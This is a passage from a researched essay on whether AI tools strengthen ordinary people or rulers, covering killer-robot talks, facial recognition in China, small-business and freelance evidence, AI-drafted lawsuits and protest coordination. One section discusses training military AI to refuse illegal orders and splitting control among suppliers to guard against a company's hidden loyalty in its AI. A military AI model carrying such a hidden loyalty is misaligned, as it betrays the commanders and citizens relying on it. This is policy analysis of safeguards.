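Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines' ability to kill without human control. The conference decided by consensus, so any country could block a deal. On November 21, it agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed military powers including Russia and the United States.

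Activists themselves say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared only in some conflicts and are not yet in wide use. Enforcement without human decisions therefore exists but is rare. A treaty might keep it rare in wars. It would protect protesters less, because the convention under which the treaty talks took place does not apply to riots and other internal disturbances short of armed conflict, so a government could comply and still send machines against a crowd in its own capital.

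### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its people comes from an older study of facial recognition cameras in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and whether it then reduced unrest.

ScienceBlog reports that Beraja and colleagues used a global database of news events to find 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and compared these with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Places that had unrest went on to buy more facial-recognition AI. To test whether the technology reduced protest, the researchers used weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that would normally bring people out to protest had less effect in places that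 already had more of the technology.

The method is better than counting protests before and after a purchase, since unrest often dies down by itself. It still cannot rule out every other explanation, because places that bought more AI may also have bought other equipment or changed how they policed crowds. A database built from news reports also misses protests that censors kept out of the news.

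The study also found that firms that won government contracts later innovated more, including in products for commercial customers. MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology suppresses dissent and government orders help the industry improve the technology. Citizens may benefit from some of the resulting products while becoming less able to protest.

China's police still had to arrest people themselves when they used facial recognition. But the technology may discourage people from protesting, because they expect the police to identify them later. Fewer officers then have to face a crowd and decide whether to obey orders. In Chenoweth's account, defections depend on large crowds, so surveillance that keeps crowds small could protect a ruler from defections without replacing any soldiers.

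### Making machines refuse

Forethought's main remedy is to train AI systems to follow the law, including by refusing to help with a coup. This could work better than relying on soldiers. A soldier has to guess whether the rest of his unit will also refuse, and he risks prison if he disobeys. Thousands of machines with the same training could all refuse at once, and the threat of prison would not deter them.

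It is hard to specify when military AI should refuse an order. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each call the other's orders illegal, and an AI system may lack the information to determine which is right. An officer could also use AI to write a convincing legal excuse for an illegal order. Armies may therefore prefer systems that simply obey. Forethought notes that military AI in 2025 followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for staying within the law.

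A machine that follows the law protects people only as far as the law does. If the law permits police to shoot at protesters, a law-abiding machine may shoot. Human soldiers sometimes refuse legal orders because they find them shameful, or because they recognise someone in the crowd. Developers could try to train the machine to have a conscience, but then they would be deciding which orders an elected government may give its army.

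Another remedy is to divide control. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalty or security flaw does not affect every system. It also proposes that no one person be able to direct enough machines to stage a coup. Orders involving many machines might need approval from several senior officers and perhaps a judge.

If an illegal order needs five signatures and each officer has an independent 50 percent chance of signing it, all five would sign only about 3 percent of the time. But a president who can dismiss officers may keep replacing those who refuse until all five agree. Divided control therefore works best when different institutions choose the people who share it. Suppliers also need to be independent in practice, since two companies that build their products on the same AI model may share its hidden flaws.

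Forethought accepts that a leader powerful enough to seize control might also be powerful enough to remove these safeguards, but argues that one person could not easily remove them all. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Forethought also thinks many leaders might try to seize power only if an easy chance arose. That seems plausible for an established democracy, where courts and rival parties can still resist, but a dictator who already controls both would meet much less resistance.

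Finally, *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI increases what a state can do but makes its leaders depend on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A ruler who no longer needs 10,000 willing police may instead need a supplier to keep sending software updates. The supplier could refuse, as CAPSAT did, and its engineers could refuse to work on the system.

This gives the supplier leverage over the ruler, but ordinary citizens benefit from it only if the supplier takes their side. CAPSAT's soldiers were in the capital and could join the crowd. A company's engineers may live in another country, and their employer may want another contract from the ruler. The ruler can reduce his dependence on the supplier by stockpiling parts, training his own technicians or running the software on his own computers. He would still need some technicians to cooperate, but he could choose them himself.

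## Whether AI help makes ordinary people richer

Few people will ever maintain a ruler's drones, so most people who hope AI will give them leverage must get it another way, such as through money. Someone with savings can hire a lawyer, turn down a bad job or wait out a long dispute.

AI advice adds to a person's income only if four things happen:

1. It leads to a better decision than she would have made without it.
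2. She has the money, time and permission to act on that decision.
3. Customers or employers respond by paying her more.
4. Competitors who use the same AI do not take the gain away.

Suppose an AI assistant advises the owner of a car wash to sell cold drinks to waiting customers. She earns nothing from this idea if she can't afford a fridge or her customers aren't thirsty. If the car wash across the road starts selling drinks too, she may soon have to cut her prices.

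There is plenty of evidence that AI can improve people's decisions and work. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage averaged 67.6 percent on their business plans, compared with 60.5 percent for students who did not. Only 52 students took part, 16 of them without the tool, so luck may explain part of the gap. Better plans also may not lead to profitable businesses.

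Employees who get more done with AI become richer only if their employer raises their pay or another company offers them a better job. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) cites research on 5,179 customer support agents, who resolved 14 percent more issues an hour with an AI assistant. The newest and least skilled agents improved by about 34 percent. But Rinehart concludes that gains on individual tasks do not automatically lead to measurably higher wages.

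### Advice to small businesses

In a trial in Kenya, Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues randomly gave some small business owners an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse because of the AI, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

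*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a trial of 640 business owners that ran from May to November 2023. Half could message the AI adviser on WhatsApp as often as they liked, and the other half received an online business training guide. Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, which mixed generic suggestions with ideas that suited the particular business. The weaker owners more often acted on the generic suggestions, cutting their prices and spending more on advertising, while the stronger owners picked out ideas that suited their businesses. One car-wash owner started selling cold sodas, a cybercafe owner rented out gaming accessories, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts.

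Price cuts are risky. A shop that buys items for $7 each and sells 100 a week at $10 makes $300. If it lowers the price to $9, it has to sell 150 to make the same amount. Its customers may not want that many, and a competitor may lower its prices too.

The weaker owners, then, went wrong in choosing among the AI's ideas. Some of the ideas were useful, but the owners acted on others, and customers did not buy enough extra to cover the cost. A lack of money may also have influenced their choices, since buying a generator takes money upfront and cutting prices does not. AI itself is cheap by comparison. Small American firms that first paid for AI in 2024 typically started at about $20 a month, according to JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026).

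This is early evidence about an old model, and 80 percent of the owners had never used generative AI before. A current assistant could read a shop's accounts and warn the owner that a price cut would lose money. That might help weak owners a lot, because the assistant would make some of their decisions for them.

A newer trial, *Mapping AI into Production*, found much larger gains in a very different group, 515 high-growth startups. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received AI models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training. The researchers then told some of the startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. *Mapping AI into Production* reports that those startups found 44 percent more uses for AI, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest.

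Here the chain held as far as the customers. But both groups had AI, so the difference between them came from knowing what to do with it. The group that had only access missed out on a lot of revenue.

The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, which an average can hide. If ten firms each earn $10,000 and one grows to $100,000, average revenue rises by 90%, although the other nine gain nothing. The real gains may have been less concentrated than in this example, but the trial still supports the Kenyan finding that the strongest businesses benefit most. It also casts doubt on the idea that AI advice makes no difference on average.

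Neither trial shows what a current assistant does for a poor person with little business experience. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, describes a trial with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania that comes closer. It tests whether voice-based training and an AI chatbot help owners borrow money and use it to grow their businesses, so it covers access to money as well as advice.

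The charity GiveDirectly offered a chatbot to 832 people in rural Rwanda who were also receiving about $1,000 each in cash. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* reports that people asked about spending the money and running a business, but soon also about matters such as family conflicts. The messages show that very poor people will use AI when they can get it, but not whether it made anyone richer than the cash alone would have.

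### More firms with one person in them

AI could also raise people's incomes by letting them start a business without hiring anyone. A consultant who left her firm used to need somebody to prepare slides, edit reports and look things up. The economist Liya Palagashvili gives this example in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026). She looked for the effect in American applications for employer identification numbers, which most serious new businesses need even if they have no employees.

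Between early 2024 and early 2026, applications to start businesses unlikely to hire employees rose 26.8 percent in the sectors that use AI most and stayed flat in other sectors. Before then, applications in the two groups had moved roughly in parallel. Palagashvili says this does not show that AI was the main cause, and agrees that remote work had already made freelancing easier in many of the same sectors.

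Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports a similar rise but notes that tax changes pushed some people who sell on Etsy and eBay to register as businesses, though they may have been selling the same things for years. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025) also reports that the number of American firms without employees grew every year from 1997 to 2023 except 2008, which means much of the trend is older than ChatGPT.

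Few of the new businesses will employ anyone soon. Americans filed 534,947 business applications in September 2026, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) projects that 29,022 of them, about 5 percent, will lead to a business with a payroll within a year. The projection for March was almost the same, at 28,980. A business without employees can still earn its owner a good living, but an application doesn't show whether the business has earned any money.

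The United States had 29.8 million firms without employees, with total revenue of around $1.7 trillion, according to census data cited by Fortune (2026). That is a modest average of about $57,000 each, before the owner pays for materials, rent or advertising. Many owners also have another job, so the average is a poor guide to their total income.

The best evidence of higher earnings comes from new firms that hire employees. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compared American industries whose tasks people often use AI for with industries where they seldom do. After ChatGPT's release, startup formation rose 20 percent more in the first group. Startups there were smaller, but total employment in new firms still rose by 7 percent, and average earnings rose by 5 percent. Some of the increase in earnings may reflect who these firms hired rather than higher pay for the same workers.

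The growth also reached regions with little venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in return for a share of them. Founders increasingly came from jobs that people use AI for and stressed their technical skills more than their ability to raise money. This is more encouraging for skilled people without rich contacts than for people without those skills. In the trial of 515 startups, the firms that learned more about using AI also wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment than the others. A founder who needs less investment can keep more control over her company.

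*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that existing startups whose work could be done by AI cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mostly in junior roles. New firms created enough jobs to keep total employment steady, but the workers who were let go were unemployed for longer and moved to lower-paying jobs.

### How many of the new products last

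*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) covers 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people launch new apps and other digital products. The yearly number of launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023 and kept growing. By 2025, launches by one person had grown nearly 90 percent more than launches by teams. The shift toward solo founders was greatest in fields that teams used to dominate, such as financial software, which suggests that AI was doing some of the work of a co-founder.

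After ChatGPT's release, 97 percent of solo launches on Product Hunt had no update on the site within a year, up from 95.1 percent before. A product without updates may still earn money, and people have always used Product Hunt to try things out. Still, although it became much easier to launch a product, these figures show no increase in how often people kept developing one.

The site also ranks each day's launches by users' votes and comments. Teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50 to 53 percent, even though their share of all launches fell, and the largest teams gained most. Kim and colleagues think teams combine knowledge and experience that AI models could not replace. That may change as models improve. But the top ten will still have only ten places, so if AI doubles the number of launches, the average launch will be half as likely to get one.

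Some solo founders do very well. Fortune describes a founder named Snyder who had no technical background but spent six months using AI coding tools to build an online platform for small non-profits. She now manages most of her clients through it and is still the company's only full-time employee. AI let her build the platform without paying programmers, and customers responded. Her story shows that this is possible but not how common it is, since journalists seldom interview people who gave up early.

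### When everyone can write a good application

As Shahidi and colleagues warned, AI-written job applications may help the first few people who send them, but employers may learn little from them once everyone sends them. There is now evidence on this from a real market.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers send a written proposal and a price. The data covered 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal matched the job, and measured how long applicants took to apply after opening the job post.

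Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average helped an applicant as much as asking for $26 less, a large amount for jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, because they came from people who had put in more effort and were therefore more likely to finish the job.

Once AI-written proposals became common, a tailored proposal no longer predicted whether a freelancer would finish the job, and employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to come from people who had spent less time on them. The average job also attracted 63 applications, up from 29, and each application's chance of success fell by more than half. More newcomers had also joined the site, so AI may not explain all of these changes.

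Galdin and Silbert estimated who would gain and lose by modeling the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removing the written proposals so that employers could see only prices and things like ratings and past work.

| Group or measure | Change without informative proposals |
|---|---|
| Most able fifth of freelancers | Hired 19% less often |
| Least able fifth of freelancers | Hired 14% more often |
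| Average wages | Down 5% |
| Jobs filled | Down 1.5% |
| Freelancers' total benefit | Down 4% |
| Employers' total benefit | Up by less than 1% |

AI helped the least able freelancers, but freelancers as a group lost because they had to compete more on price. The able ones lost most, since they tended to charge more and could no longer show why they were worth it. Employers paid less but hired less able freelancers, so they ended up about as well off as before.

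These figures come from a simulation in which employers learn nothing from proposals. It deliberately leaves out other effects of AI, such as helping freelancers write code faster. Employers might also find new ways to identify good workers, such as paying several applicants to take a short test. Even so, the simulation shows how workers can end up poorer when everyone's writing improves.

### Gains that survive competition

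Some gains last even when other people get them too. Suppose an assistant saves a woman $150 a month by finding cheaper insurance and cancelling subscriptions she doesn't use. Her neighbour may save just as much without reducing her savings. After a year she has $1,800, enough to go nearly four weeks without pay if she lives on $2,000 a month.

This gives her some protection from her employer. If he threatens to dismiss her for refusing unpaid overtime, she has time to look for another job. His AI may have made him much richer in the same year, but it hasn't shortened those four weeks. In the contest model, equal gains leave the weaker side no better off because both sides are fighting over one prize. Her decision to refuse depends more on whether she can pay next month's rent than on how her gains compare with his.

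This is a good reply to the claim that only relative gains matter, but it has limits. Savings help less when the other side can wait longer, as the landlord's company can in a lawsuit. Scarcity can also reduce the savings, because landlords in a city with too few flats may raise rents once all their tenants have an extra $150 a month to spend. If her rent goes up by $100 a month, she saves $600 a year instead of $1,800.

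The time AI saves people is harder for anyone to take back. The Cherie Blair Foundation, a charity that supports women in business, surveyed 3,072 women entrepreneurs for *Adopted, not embedded* (2026). Many said AI saved them time, but only 34 percent reported higher sales, and the foundation concludes that for many it eased daily pressure without helping the business grow. These are the owners' own impressions, but if they are right, AI did little for their income and may still have given them a free evening to look for a better supplier or go to a council meeting.

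Skills protect a person only if she keeps them after losing access to the AI. Rinehart cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 did better in practice sessions, but after the researchers took it away, they performed 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. So a tenant becomes more independent if an assistant teaches her to read her lease, but if it only reads the lease for her, she may be helpless without her account.

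The reply also assumes that people gain something, but the weaker business owners in Kenya lost money in absolute terms, as did the junior workers who moved to lower-paying jobs.

### What would settle the question

Most of these studies measured revenue, business registrations or the quality of people's work. Leverage depends more on what people have left after paying their costs. A better trial would give capable assistants to randomly chosen adults, including employees and people without jobs, and follow their income, savings and debts for several years. It would report results for the poorest participants and those in the middle, because a few big winners can raise the average. Giving some people cash, some an assistant and some both would show how much the advice is worth to someone who can't afford to act on it.

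The trial would also have to test what happens when everyone has an assistant, which it could do by varying the share of people in each town who receive one. If users gained $600 a year in towns where 10 percent of people had an assistant but only $100 where 90 percent did, most of the $600 would have come from having an advantage over their neighbours. If users gained $600 in both kinds of town, and people without assistants had not become poorer, that would be strong evidence that AI makes ordinary people richer.

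## Whether AI help turns into organisation, legal strength and political pressure

People with no savings can still press their claims by organising, suing or making politicians worry about the next election. This takes a lot of writing, research and scheduling, which AI can now do cheaply. How much AI helps depends on whether this work was what held people back.

In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald proposed *resource mobilisation theory*, which holds that social movements appear when somebody can gather money, labour, premises and publicity and put them to use, often through an organisation with paid staff. Much of the support may come from outsiders who have nothing to gain themselves. Earlier scholars had mostly explained movements by how angry or deprived people were, but McCarthy and Zald argued that almost every society has enough discontent to supply a movement at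 any time.

Californian farm workers are a well-known example. Craig Jenkins and Charles Perrow, also in 1977, compared a union that failed there around 1950 with the United Farm Workers, which won contracts from grape growers in 1970. Workers had serious grievances in both periods, but the later union had much more help from churches, other unions and liberal groups, which backed a grape boycott. The government also sided less firmly with the growers.

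| Resource | What an AI assistant can supply | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Letters, translation, minutes, membership lists | Knocking on doors, standing on a picket line |
| Expertise | Legal, financial and media advice | Willingness to act on it |
| Money | Cheaper bookkeeping and fundraising | Strike pay, fines, office rent |
| Networks | Finding others with the same problem | Trust that they won't back out |
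| Public standing | Better press releases | Backing from a church, union or local figure |

AI therefore helps mainly with office work, which is most useful where an organisation already exists. Suppose a tenants' association has one organiser, who spends 25 of her 40 hours a week on paperwork. If AI cuts that to 5 hours, she can spend 35 hours visiting tenants instead of 15. In a building without an organiser, the same AI could write excellent leaflets, but there may be nobody to hand them out.

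In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that poor people win concessions mainly through disruption, such as strikes and riots, and that building formal organisations often drew energy away from it. That is a reason to doubt that even AI help with building organisations would gain them much.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

Courts offer a better test because they keep detailed records. Zuckerberg expects justice to become much fairer if everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, but nobody has one yet. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026), written by employees of an AI company, reports that the best AI model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in an October 2026 evaluation of complex legal work. Even so, millions of people now have an AI system that can draft a passable complaint.

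*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was around 11 percent for about two decades, but had risen to 16.8 percent by fiscal 2025. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who filed an average of 19,705 cases a year without lawyers between 2015 and 2022, and 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer became slightly rarer. The increase was greatest in cases that depend on a clear written account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints, and almost absent in patent cases.

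AI is probably part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with petitions from prisoners, who generally have less access to chatbots. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more outside prison, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. A weak economy may also have contributed. A court-data expert in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* notes that filings by people without lawyers rose nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. The recent increase is much larger, so the economy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

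Zhang and colleagues also model the choice that each person faces. She can hire a lawyer, represent herself or drop the claim. She represents herself if the value of the claim, v, falls in this range:

(1 − a)d ÷ s ≤ v ≤ (p − (1 − a)d) ÷ (l − s)

Here d is the dollar value of the effort it takes her to draft the documents herself, a is the share of that effort AI saves, and p is a lawyer's fee. Her chance of winning is s if she represents herself and l with a lawyer. Suppose the fee is $10,000, drafting takes $3,000 worth of effort, and her chances are 20 percent without a lawyer and 60 percent with one. Without AI, she would represent herself only if the claim were worth between $15,000 and $17,500. If AI saves 80 percent of the effort, that range widens to $3,000–$23,500.

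People would previously have dropped most of the added claims. Someone with a $10,000 claim can now expect to come out $1,400 ahead by suing. Someone with a $20,000 claim, who would once have hired a lawyer, now does better on average without one, even though her chance of winning falls from 60 to 20 percent. AI can therefore have helped the people who use it even if few of them win.

### How their cases end

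Plaintiffs without lawyers rarely won in federal court long before AI. From 1998 to 2017, they lost 96 percent of the time, according to a study cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy looked at cases that ended within 180 days and found little change since AI arrived. Clear wins stayed below 1 percent. Judges dismissed about 63 percent of the cases, up from 60 percent before AI, and settlements rose from roughly 20 to 23 percent.

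Settlements more than doubled, from about 390 to over 900 a quarter, because people filed so many more cases. This is the best evidence in these records that AI helps people get something from a stronger opponent. Some of these plaintiffs would probably never have sued without AI, though the number of settlements doesn't show how much they received.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, scored the complaints themselves for features common in AI writing, such as very even sentence lengths. Those with strong signs of AI contained more legal citations, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and they were no more likely to win. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes being able to produce a complaint from being able to get a meaningful result.

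This comparison can't show that AI spoiled good cases, because people whose claims no lawyer would accept may be more likely to turn to AI. Software that detects AI text also makes mistakes. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that detectors disproportionately flag writing by people whose first language isn't English, and miss paraphrased AI text.

The newcomers are not mainly the poorest people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, granted to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release. State courts, which handle most American cases, may look different. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that over a third of the civil suits filed this year in the state courts of two Californian counties, excluding debt cases, show signs of AI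 use.

### How courts respond

AI systems sometimes invent court rulings, and people without legal training may not notice. In October 2026, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 2,184 court decisions about invented material, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). People representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases in an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes more than a dozen recent suits against employers in which judges warned or punished plaintiffs. Nobody keeps a similar list of people who won with AI, so the failures are much easier to count.

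Better models should invent fewer rulings, but they won't give judges more time. In 2025, cases involving people without lawyers generated 38 percent more court records in their first 180 days than before AI, and cases where everyone had a lawyer generated 23 percent more. Shah and Levy note that interim guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI.

Opponents also have to answer every filing. A lawyer in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes "scorched-earth" lawsuits in which replies to her side's filings arrived within an hour. The expense of responding gives people without money some leverage. If defending against a weak claim would cost a company $40,000, it may pay $10,000 to settle.

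Courts have good reasons to stop people from overwhelming them with AI-written filings. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court banned a disbarred lawyer from filing documents for himself in his case after he allegedly flooded a lower court with them, many written by AI (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A judge on British Columbia's highest court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to such filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). A ban on one person is a narrow remedy, whereas higher filing fees would also deter people with good claims.

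### The same tools in stronger hands

Zuckerberg's example assumes both sides turn up. In Los Angeles County in 2023, more than half of tenants facing eviction never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a *default judgment*, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. Nearly 92 percent of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14 percent of tenants, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). A chatbot can't help a tenant who never asks it a question, but an agent that reads her messages and spots the deadline might, if the notice reaches her electronically.

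People sued over debts are in a similar position. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that fewer than 4 percent have a lawyer. In the four states with data, one company that buys unpaid debts filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 and accounted for 23 percent of all debt filings. Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom says in The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that technology makes it profitable to sue over smaller balances because "the marginal cost has gone down". Landlords can buy software that automates evictions. In *The AI Arms Race Is Coming for Tenants*, the legal-aid lawyer Nori fears that tenants will lose unless their lawyers automate too.

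A company with thousands of similar claims has much more use for AI than a debtor with one. But AI may still help the debtor a great deal if it gets her to answer a claim the company can't prove.

Few patients appeal when a health insurer refuses to pay, but those who do often win. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. People with plans from the government's insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims in 2023, according to the health research group KFF, but won about 44 percent of their appeals. Those who appealed may have had the strongest cases, but an assistant that drafts an appeal whenever a denial arrives could still get many patients money they are owed, at least until insurers change how they handle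 appeals.

AI can also help courts check claims, which protects even people who never open the letter. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted default judgments. It found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and another 10 percent should have led to a smaller one. In an experiment with 66 law students, AI help cut errors by up to 62 percent on checks that involved searching many documents. The students had more time than court staff do, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how well the tool would work in court.

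### Winning a judgment and collecting the money

Even a complete victory in court may bring in no money. Nadine Fallone prepared for her British employment tribunal largely by herself and looked through more than 1,000 whistleblowing cases. In 2024 the tribunal awarded her nearly £65,000 for unfair dismissal by a London events venue, but the company didn't pay. A few days after she applied to a government enforcement scheme, the company entered insolvency proceedings with nearly £5 million of debt, and she got nothing. An AI assistant could have saved her months of reading, but it couldn't have made the company able to pay its debts.

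More than 7,000 workers have used the scheme since 2016, and three-quarters of them did not get their money, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Revealed* (2025). Workers use the scheme only when an employer has failed to pay, so most tribunal winners probably do better. But an earlier government survey found that 35 percent of winners had received nothing and another 16 percent had received only part of their award.

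Advice can help before a case begins. One adviser checks an employer's accounts and won't take a case if the company looks unable to pay. An AI assistant could check the accounts for every worker, and might have advised Fallone to consider the £6,000 her employer once offered.

Enforcement works better against people who earn a regular wage, because a court can order their employer to send part of their pay to the creditor. Pew describes a woman in Michigan who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over an old utility bill she didn't know she owed. Courts have much more trouble collecting from a company whose owner has emptied its bank account and started another company. This difference would remain even if both sides had equal AI lawyers.

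### How officials judge a protest

Politicians and officials usually have more discretion than judges, so protesters have to persuade them that ignoring a demand would hurt them. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that officials judge a protest less by its size than by what it shows about the movement's abilities. She compares a protest to the leap a gazelle makes when it sees a predator, which shows that the gazelle could also outrun it.

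Organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, food and a sound system for about 250,000 people, without email or mobile phones. A politician who saw the crowd could infer that the same people could register voters or keep up a boycott. A crowd that gathers within days through social media may be just as large without similar organisation behind it. Tufekci also argues that the tedious work teaches people to make decisions together. Movements that skip it often struggle to change tactics when the first protest fails.

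An AI assistant could make this worse by doing the organising that would have taught members to work together. But Tufekci's argument is mainly about what officials infer, and they can be wrong, since a movement that starts with little effort can still build an organisation later.

Suppose 1,000 people write to a legislator by hand, and 400 of them will base their vote on the issue. If AI raises the number of letters to 10,000 but the number of committed voters stays at 400, the chance that a given letter comes from a committed voter falls from 40 percent to 4 percent. An official who can't tell the letters apart then has reason to give each one a tenth as much weight as before.

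Officials probably can't tell AI-written letters from human ones. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,100 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the AI emails less often, but the gap was under 2 percentage points. A reply is a weak measure of influence, and few legislators had reason to suspect AI at the time. The experiment suggests that early users could get legislators' attention with very little effort, but it can't show what happens once every office expects AI letters.

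Officials had trouble with mass comments even before language models. In 2017 America's communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic. The regulator repealed the rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of them in support of repeal, and one college student had used software to submit 7.7 million opposing it.

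A single comment can matter more if it tells officials something new. American agencies have to respond to significant points that people raise about a proposed rule, and a court may overturn the rule if they don't. An assistant that helps one resident measure the fumes outside her window might achieve more than one that sends 10,000 copies of her complaint. Officials may also pay more attention to in-person meetings, but AI can't attend those for her, and they favour people who are free during the day.

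### Nepal's uprising

Easy coordination had a large political effect in Nepal in September 2025. Young people had been sharing videos about the luxurious lives of politicians' children when the government blocked 26 social media platforms. On September 8, police fired on protesters, and at least 19 people died. The next day, crowds set fire to parliament, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army took charge of security that night.

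Protesters then used Discord, a chat app, to discuss who should lead the country. One server had more than 100,000 members. Army commanders met its organisers and asked them to suggest an interim leader, and members voted for Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. On September 12, the president appointed her, then dissolved parliament and called elections for March 2026.

AI seems to have contributed little, and nothing suggests that the outcome depended on it. Some activists reportedly used it to make videos, but people organised through ordinary chats, calls and polls. An AI system could have summarised or translated thousands of messages, which might have made the discussion easier to follow.

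The army contributed far more. It did not keep Oli in power by force, and it chose to treat a Discord server as a negotiating partner. Anyone could join the server, including foreigners and people with several accounts, so the vote had no legal standing, but it mattered because the army and the president accepted the result. The government was also weak. No Nepali government had lasted a full five-year term since the monarchy ended in 2008, and the killings destroyed much of Oli's remaining support.

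Young Moroccans also used Discord that September to organise large protests over health care and schools. The government promised to spend more on both, but it stayed in office and the security forces remained loyal. Easy coordination helped bring out crowds in both countries, but it led to a change of government only where the army was willing to accept one.

### Tools for deciding and acting together

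Some researchers want AI to negotiate and settle disputes as well as carry messages. Obadia (2026), in a plan for a British government research programme, envisions agents that "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf". Other designs include an AI arbitrator and a mediator that interviews each member of a group privately and looks for a decision everyone can accept. Like Krier's bargaining coalitions, these are mostly proposals.

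Faster negotiation would not remove every obstacle. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no voluntary procedure can generally secure every worthwhile deal without a subsidy. Each side may gain by misstating its valuation, which causes some good deals to fail. An AI mediator faces the same problem unless it can check what people tell it.

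Researchers have tested AI more thoroughly as a way to find common ground. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team published results from trials of the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements for the group, predicted which ones each member would like, and revised the chosen statement in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

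This is good evidence that AI can help people agree on a text. But the participants had no opponent trying to split them, and they risked nothing by agreeing. Tenants planning a rent strike could lose their homes. An assistant could collect secret pledges that count only if 100 households sign, so nobody has to go first, but any of them can still quietly pay when the rent is due.

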